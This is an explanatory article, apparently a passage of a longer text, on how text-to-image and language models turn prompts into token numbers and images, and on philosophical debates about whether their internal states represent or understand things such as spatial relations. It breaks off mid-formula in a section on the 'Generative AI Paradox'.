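# Explaining the internal representations of text-to-image and language models

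## How these models turn words into numbers and numbers into images

A text-to-image model is a program that produces a picture from a written description. A language model is a program that continues a piece of text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Both are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic. Developers set the constants in this arithmetic, called parameters or weights, by training the network, which means adjusting them little by little until the outputs are right on a very large collection of examples. Nobody writes a rule for drawing a square or for the word "above". Whatever takes the place of such rules is encoded somewhere in millions or billions of numbers, so the developers cannot simply look it up.

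Interpretability research tries to find out what goes on inside trained networks. One recurring question is whether anything inside a model represents the things it draws or writes about, such as depth in a picture, a letter in a word, or the relation "above". The evidence is hard to follow without some knowledge of how the models work, which two prompts are enough to illustrate. "Red square above blue circle" and "blue circle above red square" contain the same five words but call for different pictures. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) used prompts of this form to train small image generators on 10,000 synthetic pictures of two coloured shapes against a grey background.

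### From words to token numbers

Both kinds of model start by cutting the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has an identification number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) examines four language models with vocabularies of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens.

A common way to draw up the list is byte-pair encoding, described in Sato and Sasano's *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026). It starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a body of text, merges that pair into a new unit, and repeats. The tokenizer, the program that cuts up text, then applies the same merges in the same order to new text. Frequent words end up whole, while rarer ones stay in pieces. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* gives the example "tiktoken is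 great!", which is split into "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". The tokenizer of T5, a Google language model that many image generators use, cuts even "cube" into "cu" and "be". *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this tokenizer splits about 32% of the words in a standard collection of image captions.

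The words in "red square above blue circle" are all common, so a tokenizer will normally turn the phrase into five tokens, which the network receives as five integers. A word's integer can change with capitalization or a preceding space. In an example from OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?*, " red" with a space in front is 2266, while "Red" at the start of a sentence is 7738. The word "red" may therefore have different numbers in the two prompts, since it opens the first and follows a space in the second. The size of a number has no meaning. Anthropic's *Tokens and embeddings* points out that tokens 9906 and 9907 are next to each other in the list but unrelated. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* warns that a number from one encoding does not carry over to another.

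An ordinary token therefore gives the network neither the shapes of its letters nor its spelling. The integer for " circle" doesn't encode that the word has six letters, that it begins with a "c", or that circles are round. But if a user types "c i r c l e" with spaces, the network receives the letters as separate tokens, and a model that accepts photographs receives the shapes of letters on a street sign as pixel values.

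### Through a language model

The network first looks up each integer in a table and replaces it with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The table holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. Training sets these vectors, and tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to end up with similar ones. The network also uses each token's position, so "red" in first place and "red" in fourth place lead to different calculations.

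The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every position a weighted mixture of information from other positions, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. In GPT-type models, a position draws only on itself and earlier tokens. After several layers, the vector at "blue" in the first prompt can also contain information about "red", "square" and "above". The vectors that a layer produces for a given input are called its activations, and interpretability research mainly studies these.

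After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which makes the probabilities positive and makes them add up to one. If the prompt is cut off after "red square above blue", LLaMA3-8B, an open language model from Meta, would produce 128,256 probabilities, one of them for " circle". The program picks a token, appends it to the input, and runs the network again. The output is also a list of token numbers, which the tokenizer converts back into text.

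### From noise to a picture

Most of the image generators that interpretability researchers have studied are latent diffusion models, a design introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels, and training a strong one often took hundreds of days of computing time on a single graphics processor. Rombach and colleagues first train two networks: an image encoder that compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and an image decoder that turns a latent back into pixels. In the generators of Wang and colleagues, a picture of 128 by 128 pixels (49,152 numbers, with three colour values per pixel) becomes a latent of 16 by 16 positions with four numbers at each, or 1,024 in all.

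Training the generator itself consists of spoiling latents and having a network work out the damage. The program takes the latent z_0 of a training picture, draws random noise ε from a normal distribution, and mixes the two:

z_t = α_t z_0 + σ_t ε

The subscript t marks how far the spoiling has gone. As t rises, α_t falls and σ_t grows, until hardly anything of the picture remains. The network ε_θ receives the noisy latent z_t, the value of t and the caption c in the form of vectors, and its task is to predict the noise. Training minimises the average of

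‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

which is the squared difference between the noise that went in and the noise that the network predicts. No term in this objective concerns squares, circles or "above".

Suppose one number in the grid has a clean value of 0.5 and the noise added to it is −1, with α_t = 0.8 and σ_t = 0.6. The noisy value z_t is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2. Solving the rule for the clean latent gives the estimate (z_t − σ_t ε_θ)/α_t, where ε_θ is the noise the network predicts. If the network predicts −1, the estimate is exactly 0.5. If it predicts −0.8, the estimate is 0.35. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) uses this estimate to decode half-finished pictures.

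To generate an image, the program starts with a latent filled with pure noise. The network predicts the noise in it, the program removes part of what the network predicted, and the process repeats. Wang and colleagues take 14 of these denoising steps; Yamamoto and colleagues take 28 with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open model from Stability AI. A single step would give a poor picture, because a network that minimises squared error learns to output an average over everything compatible with its input. At the start, the noise is compatible with a great many arrangements of a red square above a blue circle, so the first estimate is a blur. Each later step narrows the range of possible images. After the last step, the image decoder converts the latent into pixels in one pass.

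The starting noise settles much that the prompt leaves open, such as how far apart the two shapes stand. A researcher who wants to know what the wording alone changes has to start both prompts from the same noise. (Stable Diffusion 3 and the FLUX models are strictly speaking flow models, whose networks predict the difference between noise and clean latent. They too start from noise and work in steps, and "diffusion model" covers them here.)

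### How the prompt reaches the picture

Before the denoising network uses the prompt, a text encoder turns the five integers into vectors, one per token. Together these vectors are the text embedding. The encoder is usually a network that other developers have already trained for another purpose. In the T5 version of their generator, Wang and colleagues allow for 20 tokens and pad shorter prompts, and each token gets a vector of 4,096 numbers.

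Image positions take in information from the text embedding by cross-attention. Rombach and colleagues give it in the form that is standard throughout the field:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Each image position has a query, which is a row of the matrix Q. Each text token has a key and a value, which are rows of K and V. The network computes the queries, keys and values by multiplying its activations by matrices learned in training. QKᵀ contains one score for each pair of image position and token, calculated by multiplying the query and key number by number and adding the products. Dividing the scores by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query or key, keeps them moderate. Softmax then turns each position's scores into weights that add up to one, and the position receives the weighted sum of the values.

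In this example, one image position near the top of the canvas has the query (2, 1, 0, 1), so d = 4 and √d = 2. The example leaves out the colour words, and its keys and values are invented.

| Token | Key | Query times key | Divided by √d | Weight after softmax | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| square | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| above | (1, 0, 3, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 1) |
| circle | (0, 1, 2, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (−1, 0) |

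The weights are e² = 7.39, e¹ = 2.72 and e⁰ = 1, each divided by their sum, 11.11. The mixture for this position is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (−1, 0) = (0.58, 0.24). After one more multiplication, the network adds the result to the vector already at that position. Most of this mixture comes from "square", but a position lower down, with another query, could get most of its mixture from "circle".

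A real generator does this many times over. Wang and colleagues' largest model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention operations, called heads, running side by side. Over 14 denoising steps, it produces 2,016 separate tables of weights for one picture, not counting those from a second pass at every step with an empty prompt. The program compares the noise predictions from the two passes and amplifies the difference, here by a factor of 4.5, which pushes the picture harder towards the prompt.

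The formula does not account for word order, so rearranging the rows of the table above leaves the sum unchanged. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of this by replacing the text encoder with fixed random vectors, one for each token, that carried neither meaning nor context. When they added a signal for each token's position, the largest generator still placed the objects correctly in 84% of pictures. Without the signal, the two example prompts become the same unordered bag of words and give identical outputs, and accuracy on spatial relations fell to 21%. Accuracy on shapes fell only from 88% to 86%, but accuracy at putting the right colour on the right shape fell from 86% to 42%, because an unordered bag does not show whether "red" belongs to "square" or to "circle".

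### Newer networks and larger text encoders

Rombach and colleagues used a U-Net for denoising, a type of network that first appeared in biomedical imaging. It shrinks the grid in stages and then expands it again, with shortcuts between stages of equal size. Most of its operations combine neighbouring positions. *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) reports that Stable Diffusion, the open family of models that grew out of this work, applies cross-attention on grids 64, 32, 16 and 8 positions across. Podell, English and colleagues kept this design in *SDXL* (2023) but made the U-Net three times larger.

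Most newer systems use a diffusion transformer, which cuts the latent into small patches and treats each patch as a token, much as a language model treats a piece of a word. The generators of Wang and colleagues divide a 16 by 16 latent into two by two patches, giving 64 image tokens. The number of tokens stays the same in every layer, so a researcher can follow one region of the picture through the whole model. Methods do not always carry over between diffusion transformers and U-Nets. Wang and colleagues left SDXL for future work because it uses a U-Net and lacks an explicit signal for position.

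Newer models also use text differently when generating images. In ordinary cross-attention, every layer receives the same text embedding. *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the joint attention of Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, which processes image and text tokens together, so each layer passes on altered versions of both. In the older models, an experimenter could give a single layer the embedding of a different prompt to see the effect. With joint attention, earlier layers have already altered the text representation that reaches a middle layer, so Staniszewski and colleagues had to record the activations from a run with the second prompt and insert those instead.

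Text encoders have become much larger over the same period. Early systems used CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pairs of pictures and captions so that a picture and its caption would get similar vectors. Google's Imagen (2022) used T5, a model trained on text alone. Stable Diffusion 3 combines two CLIP encoders with T5, and FLUX.2 uses general language models such as Mistral and Qwen. Spingarn and colleagues put CLIP's text encoder at about 124 million parameters, T5 at 11 billion and Mistral at 24 billion. The usual reason for the change is that a richer representation of the sentence should produce a better picture. Prompts like the example pair seem to support this, since earlier studies found CLIP largely insensitive to word order.

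Spingarn and colleagues doubt that the generators use this extra information. They replaced each token's vector with an average over unrelated sentences that have the same word in the same position. The average preserves the word and its position but nothing about the rest of the prompt. With these vectors, Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 produced pictures about as good as with the full embedding, even for prompts about counting and spatial relations. The main evaluation used another AI model, though other measures gave similar results. The experiment shows that words and their order are often enough, but not that generators ignore context when it is available. The small T5-based generators of Wang and colleagues, for example, took the spatial relation mainly from the vector for the second shape, into which T5 had mixed it.

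Since 2025, companies have also built image generation into multimodal language models, which handle text and images in one network. OpenAI did so with GPT-4o and Google with its Gemini models. Neither company has released the weights, and both have published little about the design, so outside researchers can study the images these systems produce but not the activations behind them. Earlier, Podell and colleagues released the code and weights of SDXL and compared it with "black-box" competitors. Almost all published work on the internals of image generators uses open models, and its results may not hold for the products most people use.

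### In what sense nothing is seen or read

Given the prompt "red square above blue circle", the language model receives integers, and the denoising network receives a grid of noise and a set of vectors. Neither model receives light from a sensor or the shapes of letters, and no picture exists until the decoder has run. When OpenAI's guide says that GPT models "see text in the form of tokens", "see" means only that tokens are the input. Pictures shaped the weights during training, when the image encoder processed a great many of them as numerical pixel values.

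The format of an input limits what a network receives, but through training the network may still learn much that the input never states, such as how to represent a square or the letter "c". Hiraoka and Inui showed LLaMA3-8B three examples of words spelled out letter by letter and then tested it on 19,724 single tokens. It spelled 94.41% of them without a missing or extra letter, although each had entered the network as one integer. Information about letters must therefore be available somewhere in the model, perhaps in part because its training text includes spelled-out words.

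A correct answer or picture does not reveal how a model produced it, though. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, asked whether Stable Diffusion merely memorises correlations between pixel values and words or learns an underlying model of objects and how they are usually arranged in a scene. The version they studied was trained without explicit depth information, yet it drew scenes that look three-dimensional. Either account could explain why a model correctly draws a red square above a blue circle. Choosing between them requires evidence from inside the network and a definition of what it means for an internal state to represent "above".

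## What it takes for an internal state to represent something

A behavioural explanation of a model describes which outputs follow which inputs. An example is "Whenever the prompt contains 'above', the generator puts the first shape on top", which, if correct, can predict thousands of pictures. A mechanistic explanation describes which parts of the model produce the output, and by what operations. Different mechanisms can fit the same correct behavioural explanation, as two short computer programs show.

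### Two programs that sort the same list

Both programs take a list of whole numbers from 1 to 9 and return it in ascending order, so that 3, 1, 2, 1 becomes 1, 1, 2, 3. The selection program swaps the smallest number into first place, then repeats this with the rest of the list. After one swap the list is 1, 3, 2, 1, and after another it is in order. The tallying program keeps nine counters, one for each possible number. It goes through the list once, adding one to the matching counter at each entry, and never compares two numbers. The counters for 1, 2 and 3 end at 2, 1 and 1, so the program writes out two 1s, one 2 and one 3.

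The tallying and selection programs give the same output for every list within that range. But an experimenter who pauses the tallying program and raises its counter for 2 from 1 to 3 will get 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, while the selection program has no such counter. The selection program can sort a list containing 12, but the tallying program has no counter for that number. So behaviour can reveal the mechanism if the tests cover a wide enough range of inputs. Timing the programs would also help, since the selection program makes 499,500 comparisons to sort 1,000 numbers and the tallying program makes none.

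The neuroscientist David Marr introduced the usual vocabulary for this in 1982. His computational level is what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level is the form in which it holds information and the steps it carries out, and the implementation level is the physical machinery. The two programs match at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level. Moving the tallying program from a laptop to a phone changes only the implementation. A behavioural explanation belongs to the computational level, while a mechanistic explanation belongs mainly to the algorithmic level but also has to identify which parts of the network carry out the steps.

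For a neural network, the implementation level consists of matrix multiplications and the hardware that performs them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers know practically everything about this level and still do not understand the system. The borders between the levels are not sharp. In *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, Angelou (2025) calls the scheme a "leaky abstraction" for language models because researchers have to argue for where they draw the lines. A blog post of the same title says Marr was dissatisfied with discoveries such as a "grandma neuron", a cell that responds to one's grandmother. Finding the cell was a breakthrough, but it did not explain how or why recognition works. Identifying a direction in a model's activations as the location of a concept has the same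 weakness.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer two standards for judging an explanation of a model. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful, over a given range of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate states it predicts for each layer closely match the model's activations. A description of the selection program is behaviourally faithful to the tallying program but gets all of its intermediate states wrong.

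Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. Such an explanation is about the network itself rather than the product around it, refers to things really present in the network, shows how each step causes the next, and makes predictions that an experiment could refute. A correlation alone between an activation and a property is not enough, because it doesn't show what causes what. They acknowledge that the search also depends on a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise.

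The field also uses other kinds of explanation. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* (2026) sorts explanations by level of organization, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalization. For instance, an account of how a finished network works differs in temporal scope from an account of how training shaped it. Scope of generalization is a constant concern with image generators. For example, Wang and colleagues' finding about the position signal holds for their small generators but may not hold for FLUX.

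### Three conditions and a fuel gauge

A mechanistic explanation that mentions depth or "above" needs some account of what makes an activation a representation of it. Machine-learning papers often call any intermediate activation a representation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses the word more strictly, as philosophers of cognitive science do, for states that explain why a system succeeds or fails at a task. On her proposal, a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three conditions:

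- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property for some input.

A car's fuel gauge meets all three conditions. The property is the fuel level, the state is the needle's position, and the task, which the car and driver perform together, is to reach the destination without running out of fuel.

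Information here means that the needle reduces uncertainty about the tank. In the notation of information theory,

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where Z is the property, h is the state, H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty left once the state is known. If the tank is equally likely to be at any of four levels, H(Z) is 2 bits. A reliable needle leaves no uncertainty and so carries 2 bits. A crude needle that separates only the upper two levels from the lower two leaves 1 bit and carries 1. A disconnected needle carries none.

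Many things carry information that no one uses. The height of a car's bumper, for example, carries information about fuel, because a full tank makes the car sit slightly lower on its springs. An experimenter can test whether the driver uses the fuel gauge by disconnecting it. A driver who relies on it should then refuel at the wrong times. If disconnecting the gauge also turns off the headlights and the driver crashes, performance has got worse, but the crash is not evidence that the driver was using information about fuel.

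The gauge can also be wrong. If the float in the tank sticks, the needle shows half when the tank is nearly empty, and the driver goes past the last petrol station without stopping. Pushing the needle to the correct position would have prevented this. A disconnected needle, by contrast, no longer represents the fuel level at all. On a steep hill, fuel may flow away from the float, making the reading wrong even though every part works as designed. As Harding notes, theories differ on whether this counts as misrepresentation.

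In the prompts about the red square and the blue circle, a state inside the generator represents "above" if it meets three conditions. The state must differ reliably between prompts with different spatial relations, later steps must use that difference to place the shapes, and a wrong value must lead to a wrong arrangement that correcting the state would fix.

### Testing the conditions in a network

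A gauge's printed scale shows how a driver reads it, but nothing comparable shows what information the later layers of a network extract from an activation. Harding therefore uses probes, small models trained to predict a property from activations, as stand-ins for the ways the later layers might extract that information.

If a probe predicts the property well on inputs it was not trained on, the state satisfies the information condition. A probe's average cross-entropy error cannot fall below H(Z | h). In the example with four fuel levels, an error of 0.3 bits would therefore mean that the state carries at least 1.7 of the 2 bits. A probe's failure is weaker evidence that the information is missing, because a different probe might succeed.

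Testing for use requires an intervention. The experimenter alters the activations so that probes become less certain about the property, while probes for other properties predict the same things as before. If the model's output then gets worse in the expected way, the model was using the information. In Harding's example, a language model continuing "the man with the children" assigns 99% to "is" and 1% to "are". If it represents the subject as singular, removing that information should move both probabilities towards 50%. A shift to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would not be evidence that it represents the subject as singular, even if the output were worse.

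The experiment can miss a real representation or wrongly suggest that there is one. If the network holds the same information in a second form that the intervention does not touch, the output stays the same. If the intervention also damages something else, such as information about grammatical structure, the output gets worse for an unrelated reason. Harding therefore asks for many probes of the property under test and for controls on as many other properties as possible. No experiment can control for all of them, so the evidence for a representation is a matter of degree.

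Researchers can test for misrepresentation by starting from a model's mistakes. Harding imagines that BERT, an early Google language model, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher attributes this to BERT representing "waltzes" as a verb. To test this explanation, the researcher shifts the activations until probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then rates the sentence as more grammatical, the result supports the explanation. If the rating does not change, the mistake did not come from the state the researcher altered.

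Other philosophers accept much of this but dispute the condition about error. Yetman, in *Representation in large language models* (2025), leaves it out because he thinks neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. He also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about it less general. Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), find the condition redundant for their purposes, since they already require accuracy, coherence, uniformity across domains and use. An older difficulty behind this is that no representation could be false if representing were simply carrying information in Fred Dretske's sense. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a state can carry the information that something is so, in this sense, only if it is so. Harding's measure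 avoids the problem because it describes a correlation over many inputs, which can be strong even if single cases go wrong.

The error condition is worth keeping because researchers often want to explain mistakes, such as why a model drew the circle on top when the prompt asked for the square. "It represented the relation wrongly" explains the mistake only if a test could show that claim to be false. Harding presents her criteria as building blocks that different theories can use differently, not as necessary and sufficient conditions, though she adds that experimenters could treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient in many settings. A successful probe alone meets only one of the three criteria.

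### Whether text alone can give a state its meaning

A float connects a fuel gauge to the fuel, but a language model trained on text has no such connection to the things the text describes. Its states might carry information about the word "coconut" and the words that appear around it without being about coconuts. In an influential 2020 paper, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. Training text contains only form, which is the strings of words themselves. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. On their account, these intentions lie outside the text, and a learner that has no way to guess at them and check its guesses cannot reconstruct them from the form.

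Bender and Koller illustrated this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers live on neighbouring islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the objects the two write about, but it becomes very good at predicting which signals follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering the messages itself. Bender and Koller expected it to fail eventually, for example when one of the islanders asked how to build a coconut catapult.

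That prediction has not held up well. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) observed that language models already often gave plausible answers to questions of this sort. They changed the story so that the islanders may never notice the substitution. The octopus then behaves perfectly, but intuitively its messages still mean nothing. No test of outputs can refute this version, which makes it harder to answer but also means that it rests entirely on the intuition.

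The premise that models receive only form holds for training on plain text, but not for an image generator trained on captioned photographs, because the photographs' pixel values depend on light from real scenes. It also does not quite describe chatbots, which developers train further on people's judgements of their answers. Bender and Koller's definition of meaning is open to dispute too. According to conceptual role semantics, a rival view, a state's content depends on its role among other states, much as "bachelor" gets part of its meaning from its links to "unmarried" and "male". Harding cites Piantadosi and Hill, and also Pavlick, as favouring this view for language models. It fits networks well, because training places tokens with similar uses near one another. It does not obviously explain how words refer to things outside language, and Pavlick adds a causal theory to account for this.

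Coelho Mollo and Millière take up the question from there. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything in themselves, apart from the meaning that people read into them. He compared the program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads only to more unknown characters. Present-day networks compute with vectors instead of symbols, but vectors that merely summarise relations between tokens seem to leave the network just as cut off. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem, and separate five things that people mean by "grounding":

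| Kind of grounding | What it connects, for the word "dog" |
|---|---|
| Referential | the internal state and actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | the internal state and stored sights or movements |
| Relational | "dog" and other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | two speakers who settle on the same sense of "dog" |
| Epistemic | "dog" and entries in a store of facts |

They argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question. Harnad himself proposed sensorimotor grounding, but linking the word "dog" to a stored image of a dog connects one internal state to another, and doesn't explain what makes that image an image of dogs. Training on pictures, as text-to-image models do, is therefore not enough by itself to provide referential grounding.

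Coelho Mollo and Millière base their positive answer on history. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts were selected for pumping it. Training is also a form of selection because it strengthens internal states that improve performance, so it can give a state the function of representing something. A state with this function is wrong when it becomes active for the wrong thing. The function can concern the world, and not just text, only if the training task involves the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training on human feedback can meet this condition in some language models.

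One objection is that the raters stand between the model and the world, and that training rewards a false answer if the raters like it. This limits what feedback can do but does not refute the proposal, because people also learn much about the world from teachers who are sometimes wrong. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) emphasizes text itself more. On this account, if a model's states refer to anything, it is because people's use of words to refer has left traces in the relations between words, and training turns these into stable numerical relations. Ruyant disagrees about models taken as a whole, arguing in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that they represent a class of appropriate linguistic production, not the world directly.

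The dispute remains open, but researchers can test whether a state represents a property of the input without first deciding how words refer to things in the world. Such properties include whether a word is singular, which letter it begins with, and whether the prompt contains "above". Harding fixes the task in advance and asks which properties of the input a state represents relative to that task. Even proof that models can refer to the world would not show which features of the world a given state represents.

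### From representing to understanding

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it is not evidence that a model understands language. Coelho Mollo and Millière never claimed that it was, and they consider grounded states unlikely to be enough for understanding. The fuel gauge supports their view, since it represents the level of fuel without understanding anything about fuel or cars. No one supposes that the gauge has experiences, either. Whether a system has experience is a separate question, and no evidence considered here bears on it.

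In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) examine what understanding requires beyond representation. They start from the view, widely supported among philosophers, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts or aspects are connected. From this they derive three tiers of understanding, each with its own internal structure.

Conceptual understanding requires a feature, a direction in the activations that unites different appearances of one thing. One example is a feature that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, in paraphrases and in pictures, and it reached its strongest values only for that bridge. To rule out mere correlation, the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, and the model output text identifying itself as the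 bridge. This shows that the feature can drive the output. Because the value was so far outside the normal range, the result is weaker evidence of how the model uses the feature in ordinary answers, which is what Harding's use condition concerns.

State-of-the-world understanding requires connections between features, so that activating the feature for Michael Jordan increases the activation of the feature for basketball. It also includes tracking a changing situation, such as the position of the pieces in a game of Othello. Principled understanding requires a circuit that uses a general procedure instead of a store of separate facts. For example, a small network trained on addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock, at first seemed only to memorise its examples. After much longer training, it could solve sums that were not in its training data by treating numbers as angles on circles.

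The tiers let researchers investigate whether a particular model shows understanding on a particular task. Anyone who thinks understanding takes more than grasping connections, such as a body or conscious thought, will not find them persuasive. The tiers also don't settle which mechanism a model is using on a given occasion, because Beckmann and Queloz find sophisticated mechanisms alongside crude shortcuts.

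Queloz and Beckmann have since made that coexistence their main theme. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), they argue that it is unsafe to treat a language model's abilities to explain, predict and diagnose something as signs of a single understanding, because its outputs come from many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality. The inference makes sense for people, since someone who can explain a thing can usually also predict and diagnose it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates a sum near 92 while another works out that the last digit is 5, and only together do they give 95. A model may thus answer well without any single mechanism that deserves to be called understanding. It may also have a sound procedure and still answer badly because a shortcut overrides it. Queloz and Beckmann now reserve the word "understanding" for cases in which "sound circuitry",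 meaning internal structure that mirrors the relevant parts of the subject, is reliably active and controls the output.

### The case for starting from behaviour

Queloz and Beckmann think that a model's track record cannot replace examining its internals. Knowing that a model scored 95% on a diagnostic test helps a doctor little with an unusual patient. She would need to know how it did on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on which disease the patient has, and that is what she is trying to find out.

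Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, see the opposite error as the greater danger. They criticize research that finds an internal state, compares it with a list of features that beliefs, desires or intentions should have, and concludes that the model has one of these attitudes. Much of this research trains probes on activations for true and false sentences. A probe that separates the two may be detecting truth, but it may equally be detecting "widely believed by experts", which would fit nearly the same labels. One early probe, trained only on affirmative sentences, failed when other researchers tested it on negated ones.

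Friedman and Duede's main argument concerns the difference between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer may accept a client's innocence for the duration of the trial without believing in it. Both states guide action, have to be fairly consistent, and can occur across many subjects, so a state that passes the usual tests could be either. Philosophers tell them apart by changing the circumstances. Belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across settings, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede doubt that probes are fine-grained enough to detect this difference, and want researchers to begin with demanding tests of behaviour in many settings, using internal methods alongside them.

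An earlier paper, *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (2023), gives a more practical reason for studying behaviour. In 2022 two researchers suggested that OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 had a "hidden vocabulary" of invented words that reliably produced certain kinds of picture. Nobody can know what to look for inside the model until they know which strings have this effect and how far it extends.

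The sorting programs partly support both sides. Wider tests, with larger numbers or a stopwatch, can distinguish the programs without inspecting their code, but they reveal the counters only to someone who already suspects them. Friedman and Duede's argument is also strongest for the states they discuss, belief and acceptance. These differ in how they vary with circumstances, so an experiment that keeps the circumstances fixed cannot distinguish them. The competing explanations are simpler for "above", depth or the first letter of a word, and an experimenter can often build a set of prompts that distinguishes them. The problem of labels remains, because a probe for "above" could succeed by detecting red if the upper object is red in every picture.

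## What generated outputs show about understanding

*Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation* (Conwell and Ullman, 2022) examined whether DALL·E 2, a leading image generator at the time, understood 15 basic relations taken from research in psychology and linguistics. Eight were physical, such as "in", "on" and "under", and seven described something an agent does, such as "pushing" or "helping". Conwell and Ullman combined these relations with random pairs from a set of 12 things, including a teacup, a robot and an iguana, to make 75 short prompts. They kept the first 18 images for each prompt and asked 169 participants to select every image that matched it.

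On average, participants accepted 22% of the images (17% for physical relations and 28% for agents' actions). The score for actions may be too high, because a viewer can read "helping" into a picture of two robots touching. Acceptance also varied widely between prompts with the same relation. Participants accepted 87% of the images for "child touching a bowl" but only 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". DALL·E 2 could easily draw a spoon in a cup, but not a cup on a spoon. A system with a general rule for "touching" or "on" should be able to apply it to any two objects, so Conwell and Ullman suspected that the successes came from training pictures of familiar pairs. They concluded that image generators did not yet grasp even basic relations.

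### How far the 2022 verdict still holds

In *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to three versions of Stable Diffusion and counted a picture as correct only if all three annotators approved it.

| Prompt asks for | Version 1.5 (2022) | Version 2.0 (2022) | Version 3 Medium (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| two objects, each in its own colour | 18 of 400 (4.5%) | 36 of 400 (9.0%) | 252 of 400 (63.0%) |
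| one object left of, right of, above or below another | 6 of 400 (1.5%) | 19 of 400 (4.8%) | 113 of 400 (28.3%) |
| a given number of objects | 98 of 320 (30.6%) | 111 of 320 (34.7%) | 230 of 320 (71.9%) |

Colour and counting improved greatly in two years, but Stable Diffusion 3 Medium still got most positions wrong. Open models from 2025 seem to do better. *Understanding-in-Generation* (Lyu, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reports scores out of 100 on a benchmark called TIIF. On short, basic prompts, ByteDance's BAGEL scored 76.5 for attributes such as colour and 79.0 for relations. T2I-R1, which generates written reasoning about the prompt before the image, scored 86.5 and 83.5. These prompts differ from Conwell and Ullman's and from those in the table, so the scores don't measure how much generators have improved since 2022.

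Testing the suspicion about familiar pairs requires a different kind of experiment, one that controls the training pictures. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) left some combinations out of the training data and then prompted the models for them. On combinations they had seen, the models handled attributes and spatial relations consistently well, and their counting improved with more data. As more combinations were withheld, performance on new ones fell, most sharply for spatial relations and least for attributes.

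The claim that generators usually get simple relations wrong is out of date for the better systems. Conwell and Ullman's explanation of the successes has held up better than their figure of 22%. A model can draw a relation well between things it has seen related that way and still fail with a new pair.

### When one model draws and another answers

People who can draw a scene can normally also say what is in it. West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that this does not hold for AI models. Their hypothesis compares a person and a model that are equally good at generating answers to a task t:

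g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⇒ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

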